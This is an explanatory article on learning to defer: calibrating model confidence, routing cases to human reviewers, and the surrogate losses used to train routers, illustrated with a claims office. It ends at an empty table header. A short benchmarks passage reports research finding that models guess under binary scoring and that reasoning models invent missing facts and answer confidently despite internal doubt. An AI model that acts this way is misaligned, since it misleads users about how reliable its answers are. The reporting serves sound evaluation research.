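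The team then compared three signals on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. Resolution measures how far accuracy differs between high and low scores. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Apart from small binning effects, it obeys

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty,

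where the uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right overall.

| Signal | Calibration error (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error because, once calibrated, it stayed near the models' average accuracy, much like the office's constant score. Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones twice as well as stated confidence did. The probe had learned to predict disagreement, which may explain why it ranked second to agreement. These models are small by current standards, and Ding's results suggest that agreement may be less informative for larger ones.

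Earlier comparisons reached conflicting conclusions. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists one study in which stated confidence was better calibrated than sampled probabilities, one in which token probabilities were better for less common questions, and one in which agreement was better than stated confidence. It also found that the best score can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers are the same. An organisation would do better to test several scores on its own cases than to adopt the one that did best in a published comparison.

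### A judge that agrees with people at a chosen rate

Companies often use a language model to judge which of two chatbot answers is better, a job that otherwise needs human raters. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) let the user choose how often the judge must agree with the human majority, and they set the judge's confidence threshold to meet that target.

The method needs a few hundred comparisons that people have already judged; the main tests used 500. It starts at the strictest threshold and calculates an upper bound on the judge's true rate of disagreement with people, as Geifman and El-Yaniv did for classifiers. It then lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the bound passes the limit. Because the search moves in a fixed order and stops at the first threshold that fails, it can use the full permitted chance of failure, here 10%, at every step, whereas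 Geifman and El-Yaniv had to divide it among all their attempts.

The guarantee holds for almost any confidence score, but a poor score leaves few comparisons above the threshold. When GPT-4-turbo judged chatbot answers, its token probability had a calibration error of 22 points and an AUROC of 0.64. Its stated confidence was about as badly calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.55. Jung and colleagues' method, Simulated Annotators, instead prompts the model five times, each time with five example judgements from a different human rater, and averages the probabilities. This cut the calibration error to 10 points and raised the AUROC to 0.72. Most of the gain may not come from imitating the raters, since the calibration error still fell to 11 points and the AUROC reached 0.71 when the examples had random labels.

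The full system tried a cheap model first, then two stronger ones, and left a comparison undecided if none was confident enough. With a target of 90% agreement on summaries of online posts, it judged 56% of the comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever its confidence reached 90% covered 90% of the comparisons but met the target in only 42% of the splits.

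People also found the undecided comparisons harder. In a test on real chatbot conversations, an average of 82% of raters agreed with the majority on the comparisons the system left undecided, compared with 90% on those it judged. A single human reviewer taking over the undecided ones would therefore often disagree with the majority.

### Benchmarks that reward abstaining

A language model can also abstain by writing "I don't know" or pointing out that the question lacks information. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Training a model to do well on such tests therefore teaches it to guess.

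One proposal is to state a confidence target in the instructions and base the penalty for wrong answers on it. If the target is t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds t. A 90% target, the claims office's threshold for a perfect reviewer, requires a penalty of nine points.

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual knowledge from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2025), takes away a point for each wrong answer. Its main index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstaining counts as zero. In results from earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, with 57% right, but its index was only 20. It must therefore have answered about 37% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered about 6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher, at 33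 and 26, with fewer right answers. Artificial Analysis later reported that GPT-6 Astra led on its release with 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was right on 67% of the questions, which implies that it was wrong on about 24%.

The leading models have improved, but with a one-point penalty for wrong answers, a model gains on average by answering whenever it has a better than even chance of being right. A model tuned to this index could still guess far too often for the claims office. The benchmark's separate "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right, can also mislead, because a model can achieve a low rate by declining nearly everything it doesn't know, however little it knows. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Scores from October 2026 aren't comparable with earlier ones, because Artificial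 Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 35,000 questions that have no right answer to find, in 20 datasets. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog, at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. The study tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1, and found that larger models abstained hardly more often than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it. These two models often invented the missing information, and gave a definite answer even when their written reasoning expressed doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain.

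Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures may no longer hold. A carefully written instruction also increased abstention in Kirichenko and colleagues' tests. Still, a router that defers a case only when the model writes "I don't know" could miss uncertainty that a probe would detect.

### Confidence on unfamiliar cases

A confidence score usually measures how far a case lies from the boundary between the classes. It doesn't measure how far the case lies from the training data. Suppose the claims model has learned from car repairs costing up to $8,000 that larger bills are less often valid, and computes

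log-odds that a claim is valid = 4 − bill / 1,000.

The model gives a $4,000 bill a 50% chance of being valid, so the bill would go to a reviewer. It gives a $20,000 bill for a truck log-odds of −16, or about 1 chance in 9 million of being valid. The office refuses that bill without opening the file, even though the model's training data included no trucks. Softmax makes this worse because it always divides 100% among the classes in the training data, leaving nothing for "none of these".

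Distribution shift is a change between the cases a system was built on and the cases it now handles. Rabanser and Papernot tested its effect with photographs that they increasingly blurred or otherwise corrupted, and with tissue images for cancer detection from a hospital outside the training data. As the shift grew, accuracy at each level of coverage fell further below the ideal. The cases that remained after the uncertain ones were set aside were no longer all easy, and the models made more mistakes with high confidence.

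Language models' confidence estimates are also less accurate on unfamiliar data. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averaged the stated confidence of the answers that agreed with the majority. The calibration error of this average was 18 points on familiar kinds of data and 31 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training reduced the errors to 10 and 18 points, but the error on unfamiliar data was still almost twice as large.

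A threshold can still work after a shift in the data. Jung and colleagues set thresholds using answers from one group of chatbots and applied them to answers from others. The guarantee still held in more than 90% of the runs, with slightly lower coverage. The shift was mild, however, because the conversations and the human judgements came from the same source.

A second score can measure directly how unfamiliar a case is. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe several ways to build one. A density model estimates how common cases like the new one were in the training data. A one-class classifier draws a boundary around the training data and flags cases outside it. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress cases and rebuild them, tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The router that withheld the sleep-stage model's output for most children used the Local Outlier Factor, which compares the density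 of training cases around a new case with the density around its neighbours. None of these methods needs the right answer for the new case, so they can work from the day a system starts.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs complement a confidence score but can't replace it, because an ambiguous claim may look entirely ordinary. A router can send a case to a person if either score raises doubt. This leads to extra reviews, since a model can often be right on unfamiliar cases, as the sleep-stage model was with children. The detectors also miss changes that leave the input looking the same. If fraudsters learn to submit paperwork just like that of honest customers, their claims will look familiar and receive high confidence, and the office will pay them automatically.

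## Training the model and the router on human errors

A confidence score describes only the model, so it can't distinguish between cases where the model is equally unsure but the reviewer's accuracy differs. Suppose group C in the claims office, the 1,500 claims on which the model is right 70% of the time, contains two kinds of claim. In 900 of them a garage did the repair, and the reviewer, who can call the garage, is right 95% of the time. In the other 600 the owner did the repair, so the reviewer has nobody to call and is right only 70% of the time. The reviewer's average accuracy across the group is therefore 85%, which matches the office's records.

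| Part of group C | Claims | Model right | Reviewer right | Cost if the model decides | Cost if the reviewer decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garage repairs | 900 | 70% | 95% | $13,500 | $6,750 |
| Owner repairs | 600 | 70% | 70% | $9,000 | $12,000 |

The office should escalate only the garage repairs. The total cost is then $28,750, including $13,000 for the model's errors on groups A and B, compared with $31,750 when the reviewer takes all of group C. The $3,000 saved is the cost of 600 reviews that would not have reduced the number of errors. The office could not find this saving by setting a threshold on the model's confidence, because the score is 70% for all 1,500 claims. It has to use past decisions to learn which kinds of claims its reviewer tends to get right.

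### The best possible rule

Take a single case with information x. Let η_y(x) be the probability that y is the right answer, and let q(x) be the probability that the reviewer is right, among all cases that look the same to the router. The model does best to give the likeliest answer. When all errors cost the same and reviews are free, the system makes the fewest errors if each case goes to whichever of the two is more likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag state the result as a pair of rules:

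h*(x) = the answer y with the largest η_y(x)

r*(x) = 1 (defer) if q(x) ≥ max_y η_y(x), and 0 otherwise.

If reviews cost money, the reviewer needs a lead as well, such as the claims office's 10 points.

The router only has to estimate how often the reviewer is right on cases of this kind, so it doesn't need the extra information that the reviewer has. In the claims office, the router's input must show that a garage did the repair, but it needn't include what the garage would say on the phone.

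The rule for the ideal model, h*, doesn't depend on who reviews the difficult cases, so training an ideal model to suit a particular reviewer wouldn't improve it. Real models fall short of the ideal because they are too simple for the task or have too few examples to learn from. Training the model and the router together can help only because of these shortcomings.

### Estimating the two chances separately

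The most direct way to apply the rule is to train the model as usual, estimate its chance of being right and the reviewer's chance separately, and compare them. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, did this for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. They trained their main network on doctors' grades to predict whether a patient needed a specialist. They then trained a small second network to predict from the photograph whether doctors would disagree about it, and a third to predict whether the main network would be wrong. The router ranked the photographs by the difference between these last two predictions and gave the main network those where its predicted advantage over the doctors was greatest.

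Errors were measured on photographs whose grades several doctors had agreed on after discussion. Individual doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the model about 4%, so a comparison of averages would have suggested automating everything. Dividing the photographs optimally between the doctors and the model lowered the error to about 3.5%, although the doctors had the lower chance of error on only about 5% of the photographs. The router could also pick out a group, making up 44% of all the photographs, on which the model made no errors.

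Better routing explains only part of the improvement. When the model took over some photographs, the system used the doctors' saved time to collect more independent grades for each of the rest. The combined verdict of several doctors is more reliable than one doctor's. An office that cut staff instead would not get this benefit.

Raghu and colleagues also ranked the photographs by the doctors' and the model's true error rates, which a router in actual use would not have. This worked much better than ranking by the predicted rates, and they concluded that better predictions of whether the doctor or the model would err might help more than further small improvements in diagnosis. Their predictor of human error learned from disagreement between doctors, so if most doctors misread a photograph in the same way, it would wrongly rate that photograph as safe to give to a doctor.

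### When a less accurate model makes a better system

In the staged method, the model learns its task without regard to the reviewer. Mozannar and Sontag constructed an example in which this works poorly. The data contain a large group, which the reviewer classifies perfectly, and a small one. The model can only use a straight line to separate the two possible answers. No single line suits both groups, so a model trained on all the data fits neither group well. The best system would use one line to separate the groups, send the large group to the reviewer, and fit the model's line to the small group alone.

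To illustrate the loss, suppose the large group has 600 cases, the small group has 400, and the model has to use one of two simple rules.

| | Large group (600) | Small group (400) | Right when deciding alone | Right when the reviewer takes the large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 80% | 60% | 720 | 840 |
| Rule 2 | 50% | 100% | 700 | 1,000 |

Ordinary training picks rule 1 because it is right more often overall. The staged method then adds the best router for that model and reaches 84% accuracy, assuming the reviewer only guesses on the small group. A method that chose the model and the router together would pick rule 2, the less accurate model, and make no mistakes.

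A more flexible model could learn both groups without compromising between them. In part of the large group in Mozannar and Sontag's example, the boundary is complicated, but a complex model with plenty of data could find it. In another part, only the reviewer's private information separates the answers, so no amount of data would help the model. The router has to recognise cases from that part without having that information.

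### Deferral as an extra class

Designers would like to train the model and the router together to minimise the whole system's errors. The standard training method adjusts a network's settings in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. An error count can't guide these steps, because a tiny change in the settings usually changes no decisions. Designers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the error count. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it, with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, leads to the best possible decisions.

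Mozannar and Sontag published the first consistent surrogate for deferral with any number of classes. They gave the network one output for each class, as usual, and one more for "defer". The softmax function turns these outputs into shares s that add up to 1, and the system takes whichever option has the largest share. For a case with right answer y and reviewer's answer m, the loss is

−log s_y − 1{m = y} · log s_defer.

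The first term is the ordinary training loss, which rewards a large share for the right answer. The second applies only to cases that the reviewer got right, and it rewards a large share for deferral.

It takes a few lines to show that this leads to the best rule. Over many cases that look like x, the right answer is y with probability η_y and the reviewer is right with probability q, so the average loss is

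−Σ_y η_y · log s_y − q · log s_defer.

This is a weighted sum of logarithms, and the weights add up to 1 + q. When the shares have to add up to 1, such a sum is smallest if each share is proportional to its weight, which gives

s_y = η_y / (1 + q) and s_defer = q / (1 + q).

All the shares have the same denominator, so deferral has the largest share exactly when q is greater than every η_y, which is the best possible rule for when to defer.

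Suppose a case has three possible answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reviewer is right on 80% of such cases. The three probabilities and the reviewer's accuracy add up to 1.8. Dividing each by 1.8 gives the answers shares of about 33%, 17% and 6%, and deferral a share of 44%. Deferral has the largest share, so the system hands the case to the reviewer. If the reviewer were right only half the time, the total would be 1.5. The leading answer would then have 40% and deferral 33%, so the system would use the model's answer.

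Mozannar and Sontag added an adjustable weight, α, to the first term on cases the reviewer got right. At α = 1 the loss is as above. With lower values, the model learns less from cases the reviewer can handle, which suits a model with little capacity, but the loss is no longer consistent. At α = 0 the model learns only from the reviewer's mistakes. In the example where the reviewer is right half the time whatever the answer, the leading answer's weight then falls from 0.6 to 0.3 while deferral keeps its 0.5, so the system would defer a case on which the model is more likely than the reviewer to be right.

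### The first experiments

The staged method's theoretical weakness, which motivated joint training, also appeared in simulations. Mozannar and Sontag generated 200 random datasets with two groups and a reviewer who was as good as possible on one of them, and they limited the model and the router to straight boundaries. With α = 0, joint training beat the staged method by 6.4 percentage points on average and did as well as a system that knew which group each case belonged to. With α at 0.5 or 1 (the value with the theoretical guarantee), joint training only matched the staged method, because the model still tried to fit every case.

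They then tested both methods on the CIFAR-10 photographs, with an artificial reviewer who was always right on some of the ten classes and guessed on the others. Joint training beat staged training by 1 point on average, and by much more when data were scarce. With 2,000 training photographs and a reviewer who knew five classes, the joint system was right 70.1% of the time and the staged one 62.3%. The staged method trains a second network for the reviewer, while the joint method needs only one extra output. A system trained with the earlier loss, which Mozannar and Sontag adapted from Madras and colleagues, learned never to defer in this test. As training went on, the model's loss on the training photographs fell towards zero while the reviewer's stayed the same, so the model always looked like the better choice.

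On chest X-rays, joint training was better than the staged method at detecting all five conditions tested. When the artificial reviewer was always right on patients whose X-ray showed a medical device such as a tube, and right 70% of the time on the rest, joint training raised the best AUROC the system could reach by roughly 0.02 to 0.04. When the reviewer was right 70% of the time on everyone, the advantage was at most 0.01. The theory predicts this smaller advantage, because a model can't specialise around a reviewer who is equally good at everything.

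One test used real people's answers from CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which about fifty online workers labelled each photograph. The reviewer's answer was drawn at random from those labels. The joint system was right on 96.3% of photographs and the staged one on 95.1%, but the joint system sent 48% of photographs to the reviewer and the staged system only 21%. Per 100 photographs, the joint system used about 28 more reviews to prevent 1.2 errors, which is worthwhile only if a review costs less than about 4% of what an error costs. At the claims office's ratio of 10%, the staged system would be cheaper despite being less accurate. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor way to choose between them, though the comparison is a little unfair to both because neither was trained with a review cost.

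In the experiment on offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 23 percentage points for the model alone and 3 for an artificial reviewer designed to be fair. It rose to 45 when the staged method combined the two, and joint training did not reduce it significantly. A system with a fair reviewer can still be unfair because the router chooses which tweets the reviewer sees.

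### Estimates above 100%

A manager may want to know how likely the reviewer is to be right, as well as which cases to escalate. In the 2020 loss, the deferral share contains this number. Rearranging s_defer = q / (1 + q) gives

q = s_defer / (1 − s_defer).

A deferral share of 44.4% corresponds to a reviewer who is right 80% of the time, but a share of 60% corresponds to an accuracy of 150%, which is impossible. The share never exceeds one half at the exact minimum of the loss, but the network does not enforce that limit, and real training stops short of the minimum.

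Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that this happens often. They simulated a reviewer who was right on 75% of photographs in five of the CIFAR-10 classes and guessed on the other classes. For 39.4% of the test photographs, the estimate of the reviewer's accuracy was above 100%. The system may still defer sensibly, since that decision depends only on which share is largest. But a router that weighs the reviewer's accuracy against the cost of a review needs a valid estimate, and rounding the impossible values down to 100% would imply that the reviewer is never wrong in those cases.

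Their solution, the one-versus-all loss, does not require the outputs to add up to 100%. It passes each output g separately through the function 1 / (1 + exp(−g)), which always gives a number between 0 and 1. The network learns to answer separate yes-or-no questions: whether the right answer is class 1, whether it is class 2 and so on, and whether the reviewer would be right. In the worked example, the ideal outputs are 60%, 30% and 10% for the three classes and 80% for the reviewer. The claims office could subtract its 10 points from the reviewer's 80% and see that the reviewer is still ahead, by 70% to 60%.

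Verma and Nalisnick proved that this loss is consistent too. In the CIFAR-10 test, its estimates of the reviewer's accuracy had a calibration error of 3.0%, compared with 7.6% for the earlier loss with its impossible values rounded down. For pictures of skin lesions, the gap between the predicted and actual distribution of the reviewer's errors was less than a third as large as with the earlier loss. Overall accuracy was similar or slightly better. One disadvantage of the separate outputs is that the class probabilities no longer add up to 100%. Verma and Nalisnick also warn that one-versus-all methods may struggle when data are scarce or some classes are rare. Mao also lists a later variant by Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) that keeps a form of softmax but can give valid probabilities.

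The reviewers in these calibration tests were all artificial. The one for skin lesions was another neural network that received patient data the model lacked. Real reviewers' accuracy may be harder to predict from an image. If so, a well-calibrated estimate would stay close to their average accuracy and do little to help the router.

### How a review cost can weaken training

Adding the price of a review to the loss causes a different problem, because it can give wrong answers a positive weight in training. In the general version of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, each option has a cost, and its weight is the highest cost of any option minus its own. Suppose the reviewer got a case wrong, an error costs 1 and a review costs 0.1, the same ratio as in the claims office. The right answer then costs 0, each wrong answer costs 1 and deferring costs 1.1. This gives the right answer a weight of 1.1,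 each wrong answer a weight of 0.1 and deferral a weight of 0.

This hardly matters with two possible answers, because the right one still has 92% of the weight. With 100 possible answers, the 99 wrong ones have a total weight of 9.9, and the right answer's ideal share falls to 10%. That is still the largest share, so the loss remains consistent. But the training signal is much weaker, and with limited data the network may underfit, meaning it fails to learn patterns that ordinary training would have found.

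Narasimhan and colleagues (2022) published a correction that applies to both the 2020 loss and the one-versus-all loss, according to *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023). *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) adds that underfitting occurs with a single reviewer only under additional assumptions, but is inherent in the usual losses with several.

### Why the best pair is hard to find

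Consistency guarantees apply only to fully flexible models, but joint training should matter most for simple ones. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied the simplest case, in which the model and the router are both linear, meaning that each draws one straight boundary through the data. They generated data for which a perfect linear pair existed, but none of the earlier methods they tried came close to it.

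They also proved that the problem itself is hard. For an ordinary classifier, if some straight boundary separates the two answers perfectly, a computer can find one efficiently. With deferral, even if a perfect linear pair exists, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair that does noticeably better than tossing a coin. (The proof assumes that NP and RP, two classes of computational problem, are different, as most computer scientists believe.)

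The proof turns a known hard problem into a deferral problem. Suppose the right answer is "yes" only when a case lies on the correct side of two straight boundaries, and the reviewer answers "no" to everything. A router that uses the second boundary sends every case on its wrong side to the reviewer, whose "no" is then right, and the model applies the first boundary to the rest. Together they make no errors, so an algorithm that could find good pairs of model and router could also find the two hidden boundaries. Khot and Saket showed in 2011 that even a rough solution to that problem is hard to compute.

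This result concerns the worst case, so an algorithm may still do well on an organisation's own data. Mozannar and colleagues offered two. The first expresses the task of minimising the system's errors as a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem that commercial software can solve. Given enough time, the software finds the linear model and router that together make the fewest errors on the training data. The designer can also cap the escalation rate or require equal error rates for two groups of people. The program has two yes-or-no variables for every training case, so it becomes too slow to solve for large datasets.

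Their second method is a new surrogate loss:

−2 · log( s_y + 1{m = y} · s_defer ).

Unlike the 2020 loss, the new loss puts both shares inside one logarithm. If the reviewer was right about a case, the loss is the same whether the network puts its weight on the right answer, on deferral or on any mixture of the two. If it gives deferral 98% and the right answer 1%, the new loss is about 0.02, close to its minimum. The 2020 loss would be 4.6, and the network could reduce it to 1.4 by giving each about half. The older loss therefore keeps making the model learn cases that it will hand over anyway, so it does less well on the cases it will keep.

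If the types of model and router the designer has chosen include a perfect pair, minimising the new loss finds it. This property is called realizable consistency. But the loss has a more complicated shape, so training could get stuck before reaching the minimum, although it didn't in the researchers' linear simulations. The researchers could not determine whether the loss is also consistent in the ordinary sense. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) presents losses with both properties.

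On simulated data, even the best possible pair of model and router had an error rate of 7.5%. With 1,000 cases to learn from, the exact method had an error rate of 11.2%, the new loss 17.8%, and the 2020 loss, the best of the earlier methods, 21.4%. The exact method missed the optimum because the pair with the fewest errors on the training data isn't necessarily the best on new cases.

A model that has specialised in this way may perform very poorly on the cases it hands over. This does no harm while the reviewer decides those cases alone, but it could if the reviewer falls ill and the model has to take over, or if the office shows the reviewer the model's estimate on each escalated claim. Mozannar and colleagues suggest mixing in some of the ordinary training loss so that the model learns something about every case, but this removes the guarantee of finding a perfect pair.

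### Adding a router to a finished model

An organisation that can't retrain its model can still train a router for it. Mao calls this the two-stage setting, and his thesis gives surrogate losses for the router with their own consistency guarantees. A designer can train such a router directly to predict whether the model or the person will do better on a case, whereas Raghu and colleagues estimated each one's chance of error separately.

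With one reviewer and no review cost, the router can be trained as an ordinary yes-or-no classifier. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) points out that the router's choice makes no difference when the model and the reviewer are both right or both wrong. The designer can drop those cases and train the router on the rest, where only the model or only the reviewer is right.

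This quickly reduces the number of useful examples. Suppose the office has past decisions by both the model and the reviewer on all 1,500 claims in group C, and that their errors are independent within each kind of claim. Exactly one of them is right on about 288 of the 900 garage repairs, with the reviewer right on 256 and the model on 32. Of the 600 owner repairs, the reviewer alone is right on 126 and the model alone on another 126. The router therefore learns from 540 of the 1,500 claims. If reviews cost money, claims on which both are right become useful again, because handing one over wastes $5.

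*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) studied a similar router for chains of models, in which a first model passes difficult cases to a second. The router learned to predict a score of +1 if only the second model was right, −1 if only the first was, and 0 otherwise. It avoided some of the failures of a plain confidence threshold, but it could end up acting like one when the second model's results were hard to predict. The same should happen when the second step is a human reviewer. If the reviewer is right on 85% of cases and nothing in a case reveals whether it is one of them, the router can only compare the model's chance of being right with a fixed 85%.

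*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) proposes a method that trains no router. It uses conformal prediction, which gives each case a set of plausible answers, sized to contain the right one at a chosen rate. If the set has one answer, the model decides. Otherwise the system picks a person from a pool, using records of which answers each person tends to confuse. These records and the model's calibration data can come from different cases, which makes them easier to collect. But with a single reviewer, the choice to defer depends only on the model's uncertainty, so this method would send the reviewer the owner repairs along with the garage repairs.

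A router can also be wrong about whether the model or the person would do better, especially when the two are nearly equal or it has seen few similar cases. In *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, Fang and Nalisnick (2026) applied conformal prediction to the router, so that it can output a set or an interval reflecting its uncertainty instead of only "defer" or "keep". They report safer decisions on tasks ranging from images to hate speech. An organisation that uses such a router still has to decide what to do when the set contains both options. Asking for a second opinion, for example, would raise the escalation rate that the router was supposed to keep down.

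### Joint training on real people's answers

Mozannar and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these methods, on three tasks with artificial reviewers and nine with recorded answers from real people. The table shows the percentage of cases that the whole system got right. "Confidence only" is a threshold on the model's confidence that doesn't account for the reviewer's strengths.

| Task | Confidence only | Staged | Joint, 2020 loss | Joint, 2023 loss |
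|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial reviewers* | | | | |
| Linear data, perfect pair exists | 88.2 | 91.8 | 89.1 | 97.9 |
| Linear data, no perfect pair | 79.7 | 83.6 | 82.8 | 87.9 |
| CIFAR-10, reviewer knows five classes | 74.7 | 62.1 | 78.5 | 79.5 |
| *Real people's answers* | | | | |
| Reoffending | 67.8 | 67.7 | 66.8 | 67.0 |
| CIFAR-10H photographs | 96.6 | 96.8 | 96.0 | 96.9 |
| Offensive tweets | 92.6 | 92.1 | 91.3 | 92.4 |
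| Noisy photographs, level 80 | 91.0 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 91.2 |
| Noisy photographs, level 95 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 87.2 | 86.5 |
| Noisy photographs, level 110 | 80.9 | 79.2 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| Noisy photographs, level 125 | 75.6 | 74.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| X-rays, collapsed lung | 97.2 | 97.8 | 96.3 | 97.6 |
| X-rays, airspace opacity | 89.9 | 90.5 | 90.8 | 91.3 |

With artificial reviewers, the 2023 loss beat the staged method by 4 to 17 points. With real people's answers, it ranged from 0.7 points worse to 1.2 points better, and averaged 0.3 points better. The 2020 loss averaged 0.8 points worse than the staged method. It did worse even on CIFAR-10H, where it had come out ahead in the 2020 experiment with a different network.

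More surprisingly, the first column shows that on the real answers, the threshold that ignored the reviewer's strengths beat the staged method on six of the nine tasks and did about as well on average as the 2023 loss. On collapsed lungs, one of the exceptions, the threshold scored 97.2% and the staged method 97.8%. Most of these differences are too small to mean much. Each test on noisy photographs used about 240 images, so one percentage point is two or three images, although repeating the tests on five random splits makes the averages somewhat steadier.

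Experiments with artificial reviewers probably exaggerate the benefit of joint training. A reviewer who is perfect on five classes and guesses on the other five gives the router an easy pattern to learn and lets the model specialise in the classes the reviewer guesses on. The human labellers in CIFAR-10H were right on 91.0% of cats and 97.8% of horses, a much smaller difference for a router to use. The 17-point gain is doubtful even for an artificial reviewer, because the staged method did much worse in that experiment than a plain confidence threshold, and in the 2020 experiments on similar data the staged method trailed joint training by only about 1 point.

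The recorded answers also have faults. For the tweets and the X-rays, the right answer was the consensus of several annotators, and the reviewer's answer was drawn at random from their annotations. A person whose vote counts toward the consensus will look more accurate than they are. The annotators also labelled every case in the dataset, whereas a reviewer in a working system receives only the cases the router selects.

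Joint training is most likely to help when the model is too simple to do well on every kind of case, training data are scarce, and the reviewer is much better on some recognisable kind of case. An office with a large, accurate model and a reviewer of fairly even skill has little to gain from it. Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying the staged method before joint training. Their results suggest testing a plain confidence threshold even earlier, since it needs only the reviewer's average accuracy, not a record of individual decisions.

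## Several reviewers, limited time and missing data

The methods for training a router on human errors assume a single reviewer who has time for every case the router sends and has already answered every case in the training data. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) uses a team that looks for fraud in online purchases to show how a workplace breaks these assumptions. Thousands of purchases arrive each day, and the analysts have time for only a small share, say the most difficult 5%. Nobody has reviewed the other 95%. Different analysts also know different kinds of fraud, but if all ten members of a team had to answer every escalated case, the team could handle only a tenth as many.

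A company can't simply use learning to defer to improve a deferral system it already runs, because its records contain human decisions only on the cases the old system escalated. Leitão and colleagues also object to joint training because it specialises the model in the cases it keeps, so the model can't advise on the cases it hands over or stand in for absent analysts. Since joint training improved results little in tests using real people's answers, a workplace has good reason to train the model and the router separately.

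### Choosing between reviewers

Suppose the claims office has two reviewers, Ana and Ben, for the hard claims in group C.

| Kind of claim | Model right | Ana right | Ben right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garage repairs | 70% | 95% | 93% |
| Owner repairs | 70% | 90% | 75% |

The best rule for one reviewer extends easily to several. Suppose reviewer j is right with probability q_j and costs c_j per review, and an error costs L. The router finds the reviewer with the largest q_j − c_j/L and hands that person the claim if this value exceeds the model's own probability of being right. At $5 a review and $50 an error, every claim in the table goes to Ana.

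To train such a router, a designer could extend Mozannar and Sontag's loss by giving the network one "defer" output per reviewer and rewarding each output whose reviewer got the case right:

−log s_y − Σ_j 1{m_j = y} · log s_j.

The ideal shares are again proportional to the weights, which now add up to 1 plus the sum of all the reviewers' chances of being right. Take the earlier case with answer probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and a reviewer who is right 80% of the time. With one reviewer, the leading answer's share is 33% and the reviewer's is 44%. With five equally good reviewers, the weights add up to 5, so the leading answer's share is 12% and each reviewer's is 16%. The system still defers and the loss is still consistent, but the four extra reviewers shrink every share without adding anything to the decision.

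In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) found a further problem in the training steps. If six of eight reviewers got a case right, the loss contains seven reward terms for it, so the case has seven times its usual influence on the network. Such cases tend to be easy, so training concentrates on them and neglects the borderline cases, where the choice between model and reviewer matters most.

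PiCCE, a correction that Liu and colleagues published in 2026, rewards only one correct reviewer per case, the one the network already scores highest. This limits the influence of easy cases, but it lowers the scores of all the other reviewers who were right, so a small chance lead early in training can become permanent. Montreuil and colleagues simulated a team with a rare specialist. In cases that the specialist and other reviewers all got right, a network trained with PiCCE never chose the specialist, while one trained with Montreuil and colleagues' own loss chose the specialist 99.4% of the time.

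### The decoupled loss

Their loss separates the model's outputs from the reviewers':

−log p_y − (λ/J) · Σ_j [ t_j · log u_j + (1 − t_j) · log(1 − u_j) ].

Here p_y is the probability the model gives to the right answer, and its probabilities for all the answers add up to 100%. J is the number of reviewers. Each reviewer has a separate output u_j, between 0 and 1, which estimates the chance that this reviewer is right, and t_j is 1 if the reviewer was right and 0 if not. The constant λ sets the reviewers' total weight. At the minimum, the outputs for the worked example are 60%, 30% and 10% for the answers and 80% for each reviewer, however many reviewers there are. The router compares the largest p with the largest u.

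Verma and Nalisnick's one-versus-all loss already kept the reviewers' outputs separate, but its probabilities for the possible answers don't have to add up to 100%. The decoupled loss differs only in requiring that they do.

Montreuil and colleagues also proved that the system's error rate exceeds the best possible one by at most a multiplier times the square root of the remaining training loss. If each reviewer's weight, λ/J, is at least a quarter, the multiplier is about 2.8 for a team of any size. For the extended 2020 loss, the multiplier is √(2(J + 1)), which is about 4.2 for eight reviewers and 8.1 for 32.

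They then tested the losses on the CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial reviewers whose knowledge largely overlapped. The table shows the percentage of photographs the whole system got right.

| Training method | 8 reviewers | 16 reviewers | 32 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
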